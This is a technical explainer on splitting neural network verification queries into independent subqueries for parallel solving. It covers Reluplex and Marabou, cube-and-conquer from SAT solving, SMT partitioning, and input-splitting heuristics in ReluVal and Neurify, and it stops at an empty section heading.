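# Splitting Neural Network Verification Queries into Independent Subqueries for Parallel Solving

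## What a verification query is and what it means to split one

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a region. Testing can check only finitely many inputs, while a region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and an output condition that must not occur. It either finds an input in the region that produces the forbidden output or proves that none exists. Some of these problems take seconds and others take days. One way to solve a hard problem faster is to split the region into parts and treat each part as a separate problem. No part depends on another, so different processors can solve them at the same time.

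### Networks, properties and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the result. Here the activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU has two phases. In the active phase, its input is positive and it outputs that input unchanged. In the inactive phase, its input is negative and it outputs zero. The ReLU is linear within each phase, but verification is difficult because a ReLU's phase can change with the network's input.

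A property has the form "if the input lies in this region, the output satisfies this condition". *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir et al., 2020) expresses the network and the negated property together as a query, which is a conjunction of constraints, meaning they must all hold at once. The linear constraints cover the weighted sums, the limits on the inputs and the condition on the outputs. Each ReLU constraint ties a variable for the value entering a ReLU to a variable for the value leaving it. Because the property is negated, any values that satisfy every constraint are a counterexample to it.

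If some assignment of values meets every constraint, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and the property fails. The input values in that assignment are a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on them. If no assignment meets all the constraints, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the property holds. The field's annual competition uses the same convention, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). Each specification defines what would count as a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

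One property may need more than one query. Suppose the property is that a digit classifier labels every image near a given picture as a seven. Its negation is that, for some nearby image, at least one of the nine other digits scores at least as high as seven. This is a disjunction of nine conditions, not a conjunction, so a verifier can handle it as nine queries, one for each of the other digits.

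A very small network is enough to show the rest. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x),  h2 = ReLU(−x),  y = h1 + h2

Let the input range over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and let the property be that y stays below 1.5. The query consists of the three equations above, the limits on x, and the negated property y ≥ 1.5. The network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the query is UNSAT. A person who recognizes the absolute value will see this immediately, but a solver has to derive it from the constraints.

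### How a complete solver decides a query

A solver is sound if its answers are correct, and complete if it eventually reaches SAT or UNSAT on every query. Complete solvers for ReLU networks build on the fact that a query without its ReLU constraints is a linear program, which standard methods such as the simplex algorithm decide efficiently. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended simplex to networks by allowing ReLU constraints to be violated temporarily. The algorithm finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, looks for ReLUs whose input and output violate the ReLU constraint, and adjusts one value or the other until all constraints hold.

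Sometimes that is enough. The example in *Reluplex* uses the same equations as the small network above, with the input between 0 and 1 and the output between 0.5 and 1. After a few adjustments, the algorithm finds a solution with an input of 0.5, so the answer is SAT. The query with y ≥ 1.5 has no solution, so no adjustment can succeed. The values x = 0, h1 = 1, h2 = 0.5 satisfy the linear constraints but violate both ReLUs, and every repair violates another constraint. To prove UNSAT, the solver needs a different kind of step.

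Of these steps, bound tightening takes the least computation. The solver uses known limits on some variables to derive limits on others. Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x. Both hidden neurons therefore output values in [0, 1], and their sum y lies in [0, 2]. That interval contains 1.5, so the query remains undecided. The interval is too wide because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as though both could equal 1 for the same x.

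Tighter bounds also help when they show that the input to a ReLU is never negative or never positive. Only one phase is then possible, so the ReLU is fixed and a linear constraint can replace it. In the example, the input to each ReLU ranges from −1 to 1, so neither ReLU is fixed.

(Real solvers have stronger bounding methods than this, and would settle so small a query without going further. Working backwards from y ≥ 1.5 and h2 ≤ 1 gives h1 ≥ 0.5, hence x ≥ 0.5; the same reasoning applied to h2 gives x ≤ −0.5, a contradiction. In what follows the example uses forward bounds only, so that it behaves as a larger query does when the bounding runs out.)

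If repairs and bounds don't decide the query, the solver makes a case split. It picks a ReLU whose phase is not yet fixed and assumes that it is active. If that leads to a contradiction, the solver goes back and assumes that the ReLU is inactive. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of phases, a 91-digit number for 300 ReLUs, and each combination leaves a linear program.

In practice, solvers visit a tiny fraction of these combinations, because each split tightens bounds elsewhere and fixes more ReLUs. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. They proved one property on 41 networks of 300 ReLUs each using about 1.5 million splits in total, or about 37,000 per network.

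The exponential worst case probably cannot be removed altogether. The same paper argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time on all instances. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired them. The original argument for membership in NP used the counterexample itself as the evidence to check, without showing that one of manageable size must exist. Sälzer and Lange used the choice of phases instead. Once every ReLU has a phase, checking the rest is linear programming, which takes polynomial time. The problem is therefore tractable for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many inputs they have. They also showed that it remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. Because the difficulty lies in choosing the phases, splitting a query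 can help by producing subqueries with fewer undecided ReLUs, which leave fewer combinations to rule out.

### Splitting a query and combining the answers

A subquery is the original query with extra constraints that confine it to one part of the search space. The obvious place to split the example is x = 0. Forward bounds then give the following.

| Input range | h1 | h2 | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
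| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | between 0 and 1, phase undecided | between 0 and 1, phase undecided | 2 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0, inactive | −x, active | 1 |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x, active | 0, inactive | 1 |

A single cut fixes both ReLUs in each half. Since y cannot exceed 1 in either half, both subqueries are UNSAT. Together they prove the property, which the calculation without the split could not do. Of the four phase combinations, the two missing from the table (both active, both inactive) are possible only at x = 0.

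Here the cut divides the range of an input and also splits on a ReLU, since assuming that the first ReLU is active is the same as assuming x ≥ 0. In a deeper network, a ReLU in a later layer receives a mixture of many earlier values, so its active and inactive phases may not correspond to any cut in the range of a single input.

If any subquery is SAT, the original query is SAT, and the remaining subqueries don't need to be solved. The original is UNSAT only if every subquery is UNSAT. If a subquery times out, the original query therefore stays unresolved unless another subquery is found to be SAT.

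The rule is valid only if the partition is exhaustive, meaning that every solution of the original query is a solution of at least one subquery. Wu and colleagues state that dividing a query this way is sound and complete if the partition is exhaustive and the solver applied to the subqueries is sound and complete. They call this result well known and do not prove it, but it follows from how the subqueries are built. Each subquery only adds constraints to the original query, so any solution of a subquery also solves the original, and if a subquery is SAT, the original is too. If the original has a solution, that solution also satisfies some subquery, because the partition is exhaustive, and a sound solver cannot report that subquery as UNSAT. So if the solver reports every subquery as UNSAT, the original has no solution. Each subquery is also a query of the same kind as the original, so a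 complete solver will finish it.

If the query in the example required y ≥ 1 instead, it would be SAT, with solutions only at x = −1 and x = 1. Splitting the input into [−0.99, 0] and [0, 0.99] would leave out both solutions, so both subqueries would be UNSAT and a false property would appear to be proved. A gap can produce a false proof, which is the worse error in safety work, but not a false counterexample.

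Overlap, by contrast, is harmless. The point x = 0 belongs to both halves in the table, so at worst two solvers examine it. Closed ranges also suit simplex, whose basic form handles "at most" and "at least" but cannot directly express "strictly less than". The splitting rule in *Reluplex* uses closed ranges. One branch sets the upper bound of the ReLU's input to 0, and the other sets its lower bound to 0. The soundness proof needs only that any solution remains in at least one branch.

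The underlying solver must be sound, but verifiers mostly compute in floating-point arithmetic and, like other software, contain bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result, or a missing counterexample, for eight of the thirteen tools. If only one subquery contains a counterexample, a wrong UNSAT on that subquery can hide it, and a finer partition creates more subqueries on which such an error can occur.

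### Splitting inside a search and splitting into jobs

"Splitting" refers to two activities that share the same logic but run differently. The first is the case split described above, which a solver makes during its own search. Nearly all complete verifiers do this. The best tools in the 2026 competition combine fast bound calculations on graphics processors with branch-and-bound, which computes bounds for a region, divides the region if the bounds are inconclusive, and repeats.

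Branches within one search share a history, which *Reluplex* uses when it reaches a contradiction. If the solver has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth at once, without exploring their other sides.

The second activity is to write out the subqueries as complete queries and give each to a separate copy of the solver, on another processor core or another machine. The sequential verifier that runs on each subquery is the base solver, and it makes further case splits within that subquery. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source verifier in which separate components handle the two levels of splitting. An engine decides a single query by case analysis and backtracking. In a mode named split-and-conquer, a multi-thread manager starts several engines, gives them independent subqueries, and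 divides a subquery again if it exceeds its time budget. The approach descends from cube-and-conquer, a method for hard Boolean satisfiability problems.

Independent jobs are easy to distribute because they don't need to exchange anything until they report an answer. But a contradiction found in one job may also hold in another job's part of the search space, and unless the system passes it on, the second job has to find it again. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, built a verifier on top of Marabou that learns from contradictions by recording combinations of phases that cannot occur. When it runs in parallel, each subquery gets its own instance of the component that records these combinations.

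### ACAS Xu and image networks

Much of the evidence on splitting comes from the ACAS Xu networks. ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises the aircraft how to turn when another comes near. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified avionics, and then explored replacing the table with neural networks. The resulting 45 networks together take up less than 3 megabytes. There is one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

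Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles that describe its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, for a total of 300. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right turns, and the recommended action is the one with the lowest score.

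Katz and colleagues formulated ten properties for these networks, of which the first four became the standard test:

- Property 1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500.
- Property 2: under the same conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, so it is never the worst choice.
- Property 3: if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.
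- Property 4: the same holds if the intruder is directly ahead and moving away, but more slowly than the aircraft itself.

Property 1 gives a realistic example of a query. The distance must be at least about 55,948 feet, the aircraft's own speed at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed at most 60 feet per second. The query also includes the weighted sums and 300 ReLU constraints, and it requires a score above 1500. The original experiments left out some networks for properties 2 to 4. Later work checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, which makes 180 queries. The competition adds one query for each of the six remaining properties, for a total of 186, and allows 116 seconds per query.

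Networks that process images pose a different problem because they usually have many more inputs, though not necessarily more ReLUs. The image networks that Wu and colleagues tested in 2020 had between 100 and 400 ReLUs, comparable to ACAS Xu, but they had 784 inputs for handwritten digits and 128 or 2,048 for pictures of a taxiway. Competition benchmarks now include networks with 3,072 and 9,408 inputs, and one with about 150,000. The regions also differ, since an ACAS Xu property can cover a broad range of flight situations, whereas an image property typically allows only a slight change to each pixel of one picture. Halving the range of every input once would cut an ACAS Xu region into 32 boxes and a digit network's region into 2^784.

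## Cube-and-conquer, the method from SAT solving

The practice of splitting one hard problem into independent jobs comes from the Boolean satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a formula's variables can each be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The problem is abbreviated SAT, as is the answer "satisfiable". Most solvers read the formula as a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), and a literal is a variable or its negation (¬). A cube joins literals with "and" (∧). For example, the cube p ∧ ¬q selects the part of the search space where p is true and q is false, and adding it to the formula produces a smaller problem.

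Two kinds of solver dominated the field when the method appeared. Both pick a variable, give it a value and apply unit propagation. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true, which may force further values in other clauses. A conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) solver spends little time choosing variables. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and records a new clause that forbids that combination. A lookahead solver learns much less from contradictions but puts far more computation into each choice. CDCL solvers perform better on large industrial formulas, while lookahead solvers are competitive on small, hard ones.

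While computing van der Waerden numbers (a problem about arithmetic progressions), Oliver Kullmann noticed that running lookahead first and then CDCL beat either solver alone. Heule, Kullmann and colleagues turned this observation into a general method in *Cube and Conquer* (2011). Their intuition was that lookahead makes better choices near the top of the search, while CDCL is very fast once a subproblem is easy.

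### The cube phase

To assess a variable, the lookahead solver sets it to true, propagates, measures how much the formula has shrunk, and undoes the changes. Then it does the same with false. One measure counts the clauses that became shorter without becoming true, giving more weight to short clauses. Another counts the variables that received a value, which takes less computation and worked better on industrial formulas. The solver multiplies the results for the two values and branches on the variable with the highest product. Multiplying favors variables that have similar effects under both values. A variable that fixes 10 others under either value scores 100, while one that fixes 19 under one value and 1 under the other scores 19.

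If one of a variable's two values (a "failed literal") leads to a contradiction, the variable must take the other value, and the solver doesn't need to split. Otherwise the solver branches, repeats the procedure on both sides, and stops each branch at a cutoff. The choices made along each branch form a cube.

Take this formula:

(p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) ∧ (¬p ∨ r) ∧ (¬q ∨ ¬r)

Splitting on p and then on q gives four cubes.

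| Cube | Consequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q | the third clause forces r to be true, the fourth forces it to be false | UNSAT |
| p ∧ ¬q | r = true satisfies every clause | SAT |
| ¬p ∧ q | the second clause forces r to be true, the fourth forces it to be false | UNSAT |
| ¬p ∧ ¬q | the first clause is false | UNSAT |

(A real lookahead solver would not need to split here. Setting r to false forces p to be both true and false, so r must be true, which makes q false and p true.)

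One of the four cubes is true for any values of p and q. Their disjunction is therefore a tautology, a formula that is true under every assignment, so adding it to the original formula removes no solutions. This is the Boolean form of an exhaustive partition. Without the cube p ∧ ¬q, the formula would wrongly appear to be UNSAT. The cubes can differ in length. For example, p, ¬p ∧ q and ¬p ∧ ¬q also cover every assignment.

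The tautology condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. *Smart Cubing for Graph Search* (2025) points out that the formula restricted to the cubes only has to be satisfiable exactly when the original is. In the example, ¬p ∧ ¬q can be left out because the first clause already excludes it. Lookahead solvers use this when they refute a branch themselves, passing on a clause that rules out the branch instead of a cube.

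### When to stop splitting

Stopping every branch after the same number of decisions limits the number of cubes to a known maximum, but the cubes vary widely in difficulty because one value of a variable often forces many more assignments than the other. On small combinatorial problems, the cubes are more similar in difficulty if each branch stops once a fixed share of the variables, say 10%, have values. This rule works poorly on industrial formulas, where reaching 10% sometimes takes a single decision and sometimes more than 100.

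Heule and colleagues combined the two counts. A branch stops when

d × a > θ × n,

where d is the number of decisions on the branch, a is the number of variables with values (including the decisions), n is the number of variables in the formula, and θ is a threshold. With 1,000 variables and θ = 5, a branch of 10 decisions stops if more than 500 variables have values, and a branch of 20 decisions stops at more than 250.

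The threshold starts at 1,000, high enough that the solver will lower it before cutting anything off. It rises by 5% at every node and falls by 30% whenever lookahead refutes a branch or goes deeper than 20 decisions. A refuted branch suggests that the splitting has gone too far, because a CDCL solver would probably have found the same contradiction faster and might have learned a shorter clause from it.

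If the problem is split into too few cubes, its hard parts stay undivided, and a single slow cube can keep one processor busy long after the others have finished. If it is split into too many, the solver spends time on lookahead in branches that were already easy, then refutes many cubes separately that it could have refuted together. Both problems can occur in the same run. *Concurrent Cube-and-Conquer* (van der Tak, Heule and Biere, 2014) describes runs in which thousands or millions of cubes are solved almost instantly while one or two take most of the time.

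### The conquer phase and the first results

The CDCL solver assumes the cubes one at a time. When it refutes a cube, it can often identify which literals caused the contradiction. If the cube was x5 ∧ x7 ∧ x8 ∧ x2 and the contradiction needed only x8 and x2, the solver can add the clause ¬x8 ∨ ¬x2, which immediately refutes every other cube containing both literals.

One of the first test problems was to prove that any division of the numbers 1 to 218 into two groups puts three evenly spaced numbers in the first group or fifteen evenly spaced numbers in the second. The best single solver needed about 20 hours. Heule and colleagues split the problem into 32,331 cubes and solved them all in about 4 hours on a single core, so splitting saved work even without parallel hardware. No cube took longer than 5 seconds, and they estimated that this would have kept more than 2,000 processors evenly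 busy.

They also tried industrial problems that no solver had finished in the 2009 SAT competition. For one, which checks whether hardware multipliers are equivalent, the lookahead phase produced 83,079 cubes in under two minutes, and 12 cores solved them in 24 minutes. Two portfolio solvers, which run differently configured solvers in parallel on the whole formula, found no answer in four hours. But on two very large formulas, the portfolio solvers finished within about an hour and a half, while cube-and-conquer did not finish. Another problem took 5,561 seconds on 12 cores but 2,632 on one, apparently because a single cube accounted for most of the work.

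### Concurrent and distributed versions

Cases where cube-and-conquer does poorly turned out to be common. Van der Tak and colleagues tested both methods on the industrial problems of the 2009 competition with a limit of 900 seconds. Plain CDCL solved 171 problems and cube-and-conquer solved 114. They attribute this to decisions that sometimes barely simplify the formula, leaving the solver with two problems of nearly the original difficulty instead of one.

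In their concurrent version, a lookahead solver and a CDCL solver work on the same branch at the same time. If the CDCL solver refutes the branch before lookahead has chosen the next variable, both move on, so the method doesn't need to predict how hard a cube will be. A later version restored a cutoff so that several CDCL solvers could share the remaining cubes. The concurrent run also shows early whether splitting suits the problem. The program switches to plain CDCL if lookahead has refuted ten or fewer cubes after five seconds, or if a branch contains too many choices that should each have shrunk the formula a lot. Under this test, the program kept splitting on only 44 of the 292 industrial problems from 2009.

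*Distributed Cube and Conquer with Paracooba* (Heisinger, Fleury and Biere, 2020) presents a tool that automatically distributes cubes over many machines, which users previously had to organize by hand. Paracooba gives every machine the full formula and the tree of cubes, so a job is just a path in the tree, which fits in a 64-bit number. On a circuit-equivalence problem with 52,520 cubes, the solving time fell from 23 hours 28 minutes on one thread to 3 minutes 22 seconds on 512 threads, a speedup of 418. Most cubes took a few seconds, but some took more than a minute, so after two minutes only five solvers were still running and the others had no cubes left to solve.

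Sources disagree somewhat about how much such results depend on knowledge of the problem. *Producing Proofs of Unsatisfiability with Distributed Clause-Sharing SAT Solvers* credits cube-and-conquer with near-linear speedups on thousands of cores, but only for specific problems and with domain knowledge about where to split. *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025), which applies the method to a conjecture in graph theory, finds general-purpose splitting tools effective but acknowledges that other problems have required hand-designed splits.

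### Adding arithmetic

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) is an intermediate case between Boolean satisfiability and neural network verification. An SMT formula has the logical structure of a Boolean formula, but some of its variables stand for statements in a mathematical theory, such as the inequality a ≤ b between two real numbers. A CDCL solver handles the logic, and a second procedure, usually simplex for linear inequalities, checks whether the chosen statements can all be true at once.

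*Lookahead in Partitioning SMT* (Hyvärinen, Marescotti and Sharygina, 2021) adapted the cube phase to this setting. The algorithm counts how many further literals follow from assuming each candidate true and from assuming it false, and uses the smaller count as the candidate's score. The SMT solver learns clauses while it builds the tree, and a new clause can change scores near the root, so the algorithm restarts the tree when a contradiction sends the solver back to an earlier decision. For 98% of the linear arithmetic benchmarks, it produced 16 pieces, or solved the problem while splitting it, within two hours. It usually needed a few seconds for problems about equality, where the theory procedure takes less computation.

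Splitting did not always help. Hyvärinen and colleagues took 144 linear-arithmetic problems that a single solver finished in 100 to 1,000 seconds, split each in two and solved the halves in parallel. About 60% got faster, but some took up to six times as long, even excluding partitioning time. One problem kept getting slower as the number of pieces grew to 2,048. The likely cause is the way lookahead interacts with simplex, which keeps a candidate solution and repairs it whenever a new inequality contradicts it. SMT solvers normally prefer to branch on inequalities that the candidate already satisfies, but lookahead ignores the candidate and can force a long series of repairs.

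This is directly relevant to neural networks because Reluplex and Marabou also build on simplex. The SMT benchmarks don't provide evidence about network queries, but Wu and colleagues saw the same problem in Marabou, where many possible splits leave at least one of the two subqueries taking about as long as the original query or longer.

### What carries over to networks

A ReLU constraint is a choice between two sets of linear constraints, so a network query is a logical formula over linear arithmetic. Early verifiers passed these formulas to general SMT solvers, which could handle only networks with tens of neurons. Specialized verifiers keep the logic of cube-and-conquer but replace its components.

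| SAT solving | Network verification |
|---|---|
| variable, true or false | ReLU, active or inactive |
| cube of literals | conjunction of assumed ReLU phases |
| unit propagation | bound tightening |
| variable forced by propagation | fixed ReLU |
| CDCL solver for each cube | base solver for each subquery |
| none | cut in the range of an input |

Phase assumptions on two ReLUs give four cubes exactly as p and q do, and the answers combine in the same way.

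A search step takes much more computation in neural network verification than in SAT solving. Unit propagation looks up the clauses that contain a variable, while tightening bounds means recalculating ranges through the layers of the network, and checking whether a set of phases is possible requires solving a linear program. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so full lookahead would test up to 600 assumptions at every node. If each solver call took at most two seconds, a single node could take up to 20 minutes on one processor. By comparison, the Boolean lookahead solver behind Paracooba generated all 52,520 of its cubes in under 10 seconds.

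Wu and colleagues choose which ReLU to split on by its polarity, which can be computed almost instantly from the bounds on the ReLU's input, rather than by lookahead. They use two-second solver calls only in a preprocessing step, where they assume one phase of a ReLU and, if the solver returns UNSAT, fix the ReLU in the other phase. This is the failed-literal test with a slower solver call in place of unit propagation.

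The computation required also limits the number of subqueries. Partitions of network queries typically have tens to thousands of pieces, whereas a well-known SAT proof about Pythagorean triples used a million cubes. Marabou's split-and-conquer mode starts with one subquery per processor, eight in the main experiments of 2020, and splits a subquery into four when it times out. The 2020 version also did not learn from contradictions as a CDCL solver does, so refuting one subquery did not help it solve the next.

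A verifier can also split a query on the network's inputs, which has no counterpart in Boolean formulas. Each input ranges over an interval that the verifier can cut at any point and then cut again, whereas a Boolean variable has only two values and can be split only once. There is no limit on the number of input splits, unlike phase splits, which run out after at most one for each ReLU. However, a cut through an input range may leave every ReLU undecided.

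### Learned and tree-search methods

An ordinary lookahead solver scores a split by its immediate effect. *AlphaMapleSAT* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses Monte Carlo tree search to look several splits ahead. Before each decision, it tries ten sequences of further splits and scores them by how many values propagation forces for each literal in the cube. On three families of combinatorial problems, using 128 cores, it reduced total time by a factor of 1.61 to 7.57 compared with March, the standard lookahead splitter. *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems* (Li, Duggan and colleagues, 2025) applies AlphaMapleSAT to problems about Ramsey numbers, which concern unavoidable patterns in colored graphs. For one of these problems, the processor time spent on solving fell from 18.5 hours to 6.2.

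Other work trains a model to choose the split. Gao and Yao (2026), in *Learning Splitting Heuristics for Parallel String Solvers*, predict how long a problem will take after a given split. They measure this as the longer of the two solving times if both halves are UNSAT, since the halves run in parallel, and as the sum if a half times out and neither is SAT. On string constraints, using 32 threads, the learned choices gave average speedups of 1.44 and 1.59 over the built-in lookahead of two solvers.

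In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to pick the variable to split on. Given five attempts at each of 100 competition formulas, the model solved 53, as many as the best hand-designed rule. With a single attempt, the model solved 46 and the rule solved 52. AlphaMapleSAT solved 56 per run in the same setup. The model's context window limited the test to formulas with at most 600 variables and 1,000 clauses, far smaller than those that usually need cube-and-conquer. *Cubing for Tuning* (2025) uses cubes to choose solver settings.

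None of the work described here tests these methods for choosing cubes on network queries, though Erata and colleagues name SMT as a possible extension. Tree search would be hard to transfer directly because it multiplies the number of trial propagations, which take much more computation on a network than in SAT. A trained predictor might fit better if it could use bounds the verifier has already computed, but Gao and Yao's predictor still runs a short trial propagation on both sides of every candidate.

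## Splitting the input region

The simplest way to divide a query is to halve the range of one input variable. The verifier makes two copies of the query that differ only in the limits on that variable. The two copies cover every input in the original query because the halves cover the whole range. The verifier then tightens bounds again in each copy, starting from the new limits. To get more subqueries, it splits the copies again in the same way.

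Wu and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x1 in [−2, 1] and x2 in [−2, 2]. Splitting the range of x1 at its midpoint, −0.5, produces one subquery with x1 in [−2, −0.5] and another with x1 in [−0.5, 1]. The range of x2 and all other constraints stay the same.

Suppose this network contains a ReLU whose input is z = 4x1 + x2. The table shows what happens to the ReLU if the verifier splits the range of x1 or, alternatively, the range of x2.

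| Region | Range of z | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| whole region | −10 to 6 | undecided |
| −2 ≤ x1 ≤ −0.5 | −10 to 0 | inactive |
| −0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 | −4 to 6 | undecided |
| −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0 | −10 to 4 | undecided |
| 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2 | −8 to 6 | undecided |

Cutting x1 fixes the ReLU in one of the halves. Cutting x2 also produces two subqueries, but the ReLU remains undecided in both.

### Why smaller boxes are easier

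The input ranges together form a box. Bounds calculated over a box are usually too wide, as they were for the absolute-value network. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a network with inputs x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, another x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 20.

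The hidden neurons range over [11, 27] and [5, 11], so simple interval arithmetic puts the output between 0 and 22. An output of 22 would require x = 6 and y = 5 for one neuron but x = 4 and y = 1 for the other, which is impossible. Halving the range of y gives output ranges of [2, 16] and [6, 20], which proves the property. Halving the range of x gives [1, 20] and [2, 21], which narrowly fails to prove it.

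(The output is really x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16. A verifier that carries such formulas through the network, instead of plain numbers, needs no cut here. It starts to lose accuracy when it reaches an undecided ReLU, which no single linear formula can describe.)

Verifiers often enclose an undecided ReLU between straight lines. If its input lies in [l, u], the upper line exceeds the true output by as much as −lu/(u − l), according to *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). For an input in [−1, 1], the largest error is 0.5. If a cut narrows the range to [−0.5, 0.5], the largest error falls to 0.25, and if the new range excludes 0, the ReLU is fixed and there is no error. Errors in early layers carry forward, so a small reduction there can fix ReLUs in later layers.

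Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) note in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* that the combined output estimates for the two halves of a box never extend beyond the estimate for the whole box. Once every ReLU in a box is fixed, the network is linear there and the estimate is exact.

This is why cutting a query can reduce the total work even on one processor. Suppose a query has 40 undecided ReLUs, which allow up to 2^40 combinations of phases. If each half has 35, the halves together allow up to 2 × 2^35 = 2^36 combinations, a sixteenth as many. If each half has 39, the total doesn't change, and if the cut fixes no ReLUs, the total doubles. These are worst-case counts, but they show that a cut should fix more than one ReLU per half on average to reduce the total.

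### Choosing which input to cut

The most obvious rule is to cut the input with the widest range. This takes almost no computation, but the choice of input depends on the units. In an ACAS Xu query, the distance may range over thousands of feet, while an angle in radians can range over at most about 6.3, so the rule would cut the distance many times before it cut an angle. Scaling the inputs to similar ranges helps, but two inputs with equal ranges can still have very different effects on the output.

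Researchers in numerical optimization faced the same problem before neural network verifiers existed. In *Where to Bisect a Box?*, Kearfott and Kreinovich report that a rule due to Dietmar Ratz performs much better than the traditional choice of cutting the widest side. Ratz's rule multiplies the width of each side by the absolute value of the function's derivative in that direction, and cuts the side with the largest product. If the function is roughly linear, the width of its output range is the sum of these products, so halving the largest one narrows the range most. Kearfott and Kreinovich also proved that this is the only rule that picks the widest side when all the derivatives are equal and makes the same choice in any units.

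In the example with z = 4x1 + x2, the widest-range rule cuts x2, whose range is 4 wide, and fixes nothing. Ratz's rule multiplies each input's coefficient by the width of its range, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 for x1 and 1 × 4 = 4 for x2, so it cuts x1.

A network's derivative varies from point to point, so the verifier has to bound it over the whole box. ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues introduced with symbolic intervals, computes these bounds backwards from the output. An active ReLU has derivative 1 and an inactive one has derivative 0, so ReluVal gives an undecided ReLU the interval [0, 1]. It multiplies these intervals by the weights, layer by layer, to get an interval for the derivative with respect to each input. It then multiplies the largest absolute value in each interval by the width of that input's range, and splits the range of the input with the highest product.

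The derivatives can also make some cuts unnecessary. If the interval for an input's derivative doesn't contain 0, the output only rises or only falls as that input increases. The output's extremes then lie at the ends of the input's range, so ReluVal checks those two values instead of cutting the range.

The influence rule reduced the average depth of ReluVal's search tree by about 11% and its running time by up to 96%, compared with cutting the inputs in a fixed order. A small reduction in depth can save a lot of time because each extra level can double the number of boxes. The check for rising or falling outputs barely changed the depth but reduced running time by about 17%.

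Rubies-Royo and colleagues argue that bounds on derivatives are still a poor guide. The upper bound may be far above any derivative the network actually has, or the network may reach it only in a tiny part of the box. They say the error comes from the undecided ReLUs, so a rule should estimate how much each cut would tighten the bounds on those ReLUs. Their method computes these bounds with linear programs. The solver also returns "shadow prices", which measure how much the optimum would change if a constraint moved slightly. The shadow prices for the sides of the box indicate which cut would tighten the ReLU bounds most, and using them takes almost no extra computation once the solver has calculated the bounds. On ACAS Xu, this method produced considerably fewer boxes than the derivative rule.

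The 2019 version of Marabou chose which input to split by running the network on repeated samples. Wu and colleagues report that the sampling added considerable overhead, and that both this method and the widest-range rule work reasonably well on networks with few inputs. This is plausible for ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. If the inputs are suitably scaled, the widest-range rule splits all five after a few cuts, so a bad choice delays a useful cut but doesn't prevent it.

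### The splitting procedures of ReluVal and Neurify

ReluVal searches only by splitting the input region. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes it as combining symbolic calculation of the reachable outputs with a search that refines input intervals. For each box of inputs, ReluVal calculates bounds on the outputs. If the bounds satisfy the property, the box is verified. Otherwise, ReluVal runs the network on a sample point, by default the center of the box, to check whether it is a counterexample. If it isn't, ReluVal splits the box in two and repeats these steps on each half.

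Because the pieces are boxes, they also show where in the input region a property fails. In one test, Wang and colleagues fixed four of the ACAS Xu inputs, let the distance vary from 400 to 10,000 feet, and set ReluVal to keep splitting after it found a counterexample. ReluVal divided the range into 262,144 intervals and established that all the counterexamples lay above about 6,402 feet.

Neurify, the same group's next verifier, calculates tighter bounds. It splits the input region on ACAS Xu, but on networks with more inputs it applies the influence measure to ReLUs. It ranks the undecided ReLUs by the derivative of the output with respect to each ReLU's input, and splits the highest-ranked one into its two phases. A linear solver checks both cases, and if neither has a solution, that part of the search is finished. If one does, Neurify runs the network on the solution to check whether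 it is a real counterexample, because the approximations may have produced a false one. If it is false, Neurify splits another ReLU.

To compare input splitting with ReLU splitting, Wang and colleagues gave ReluVal, which splits inputs, the same tighter bounds as the verifier that splits on ReLUs, and ran both on digit-recognition networks with 784 inputs. ReluVal usually timed out when the property allowed large changes to the pixels, and splitting on ReLUs resolved up to 65% more cases.

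### Venus: cutting inputs, then switching methods

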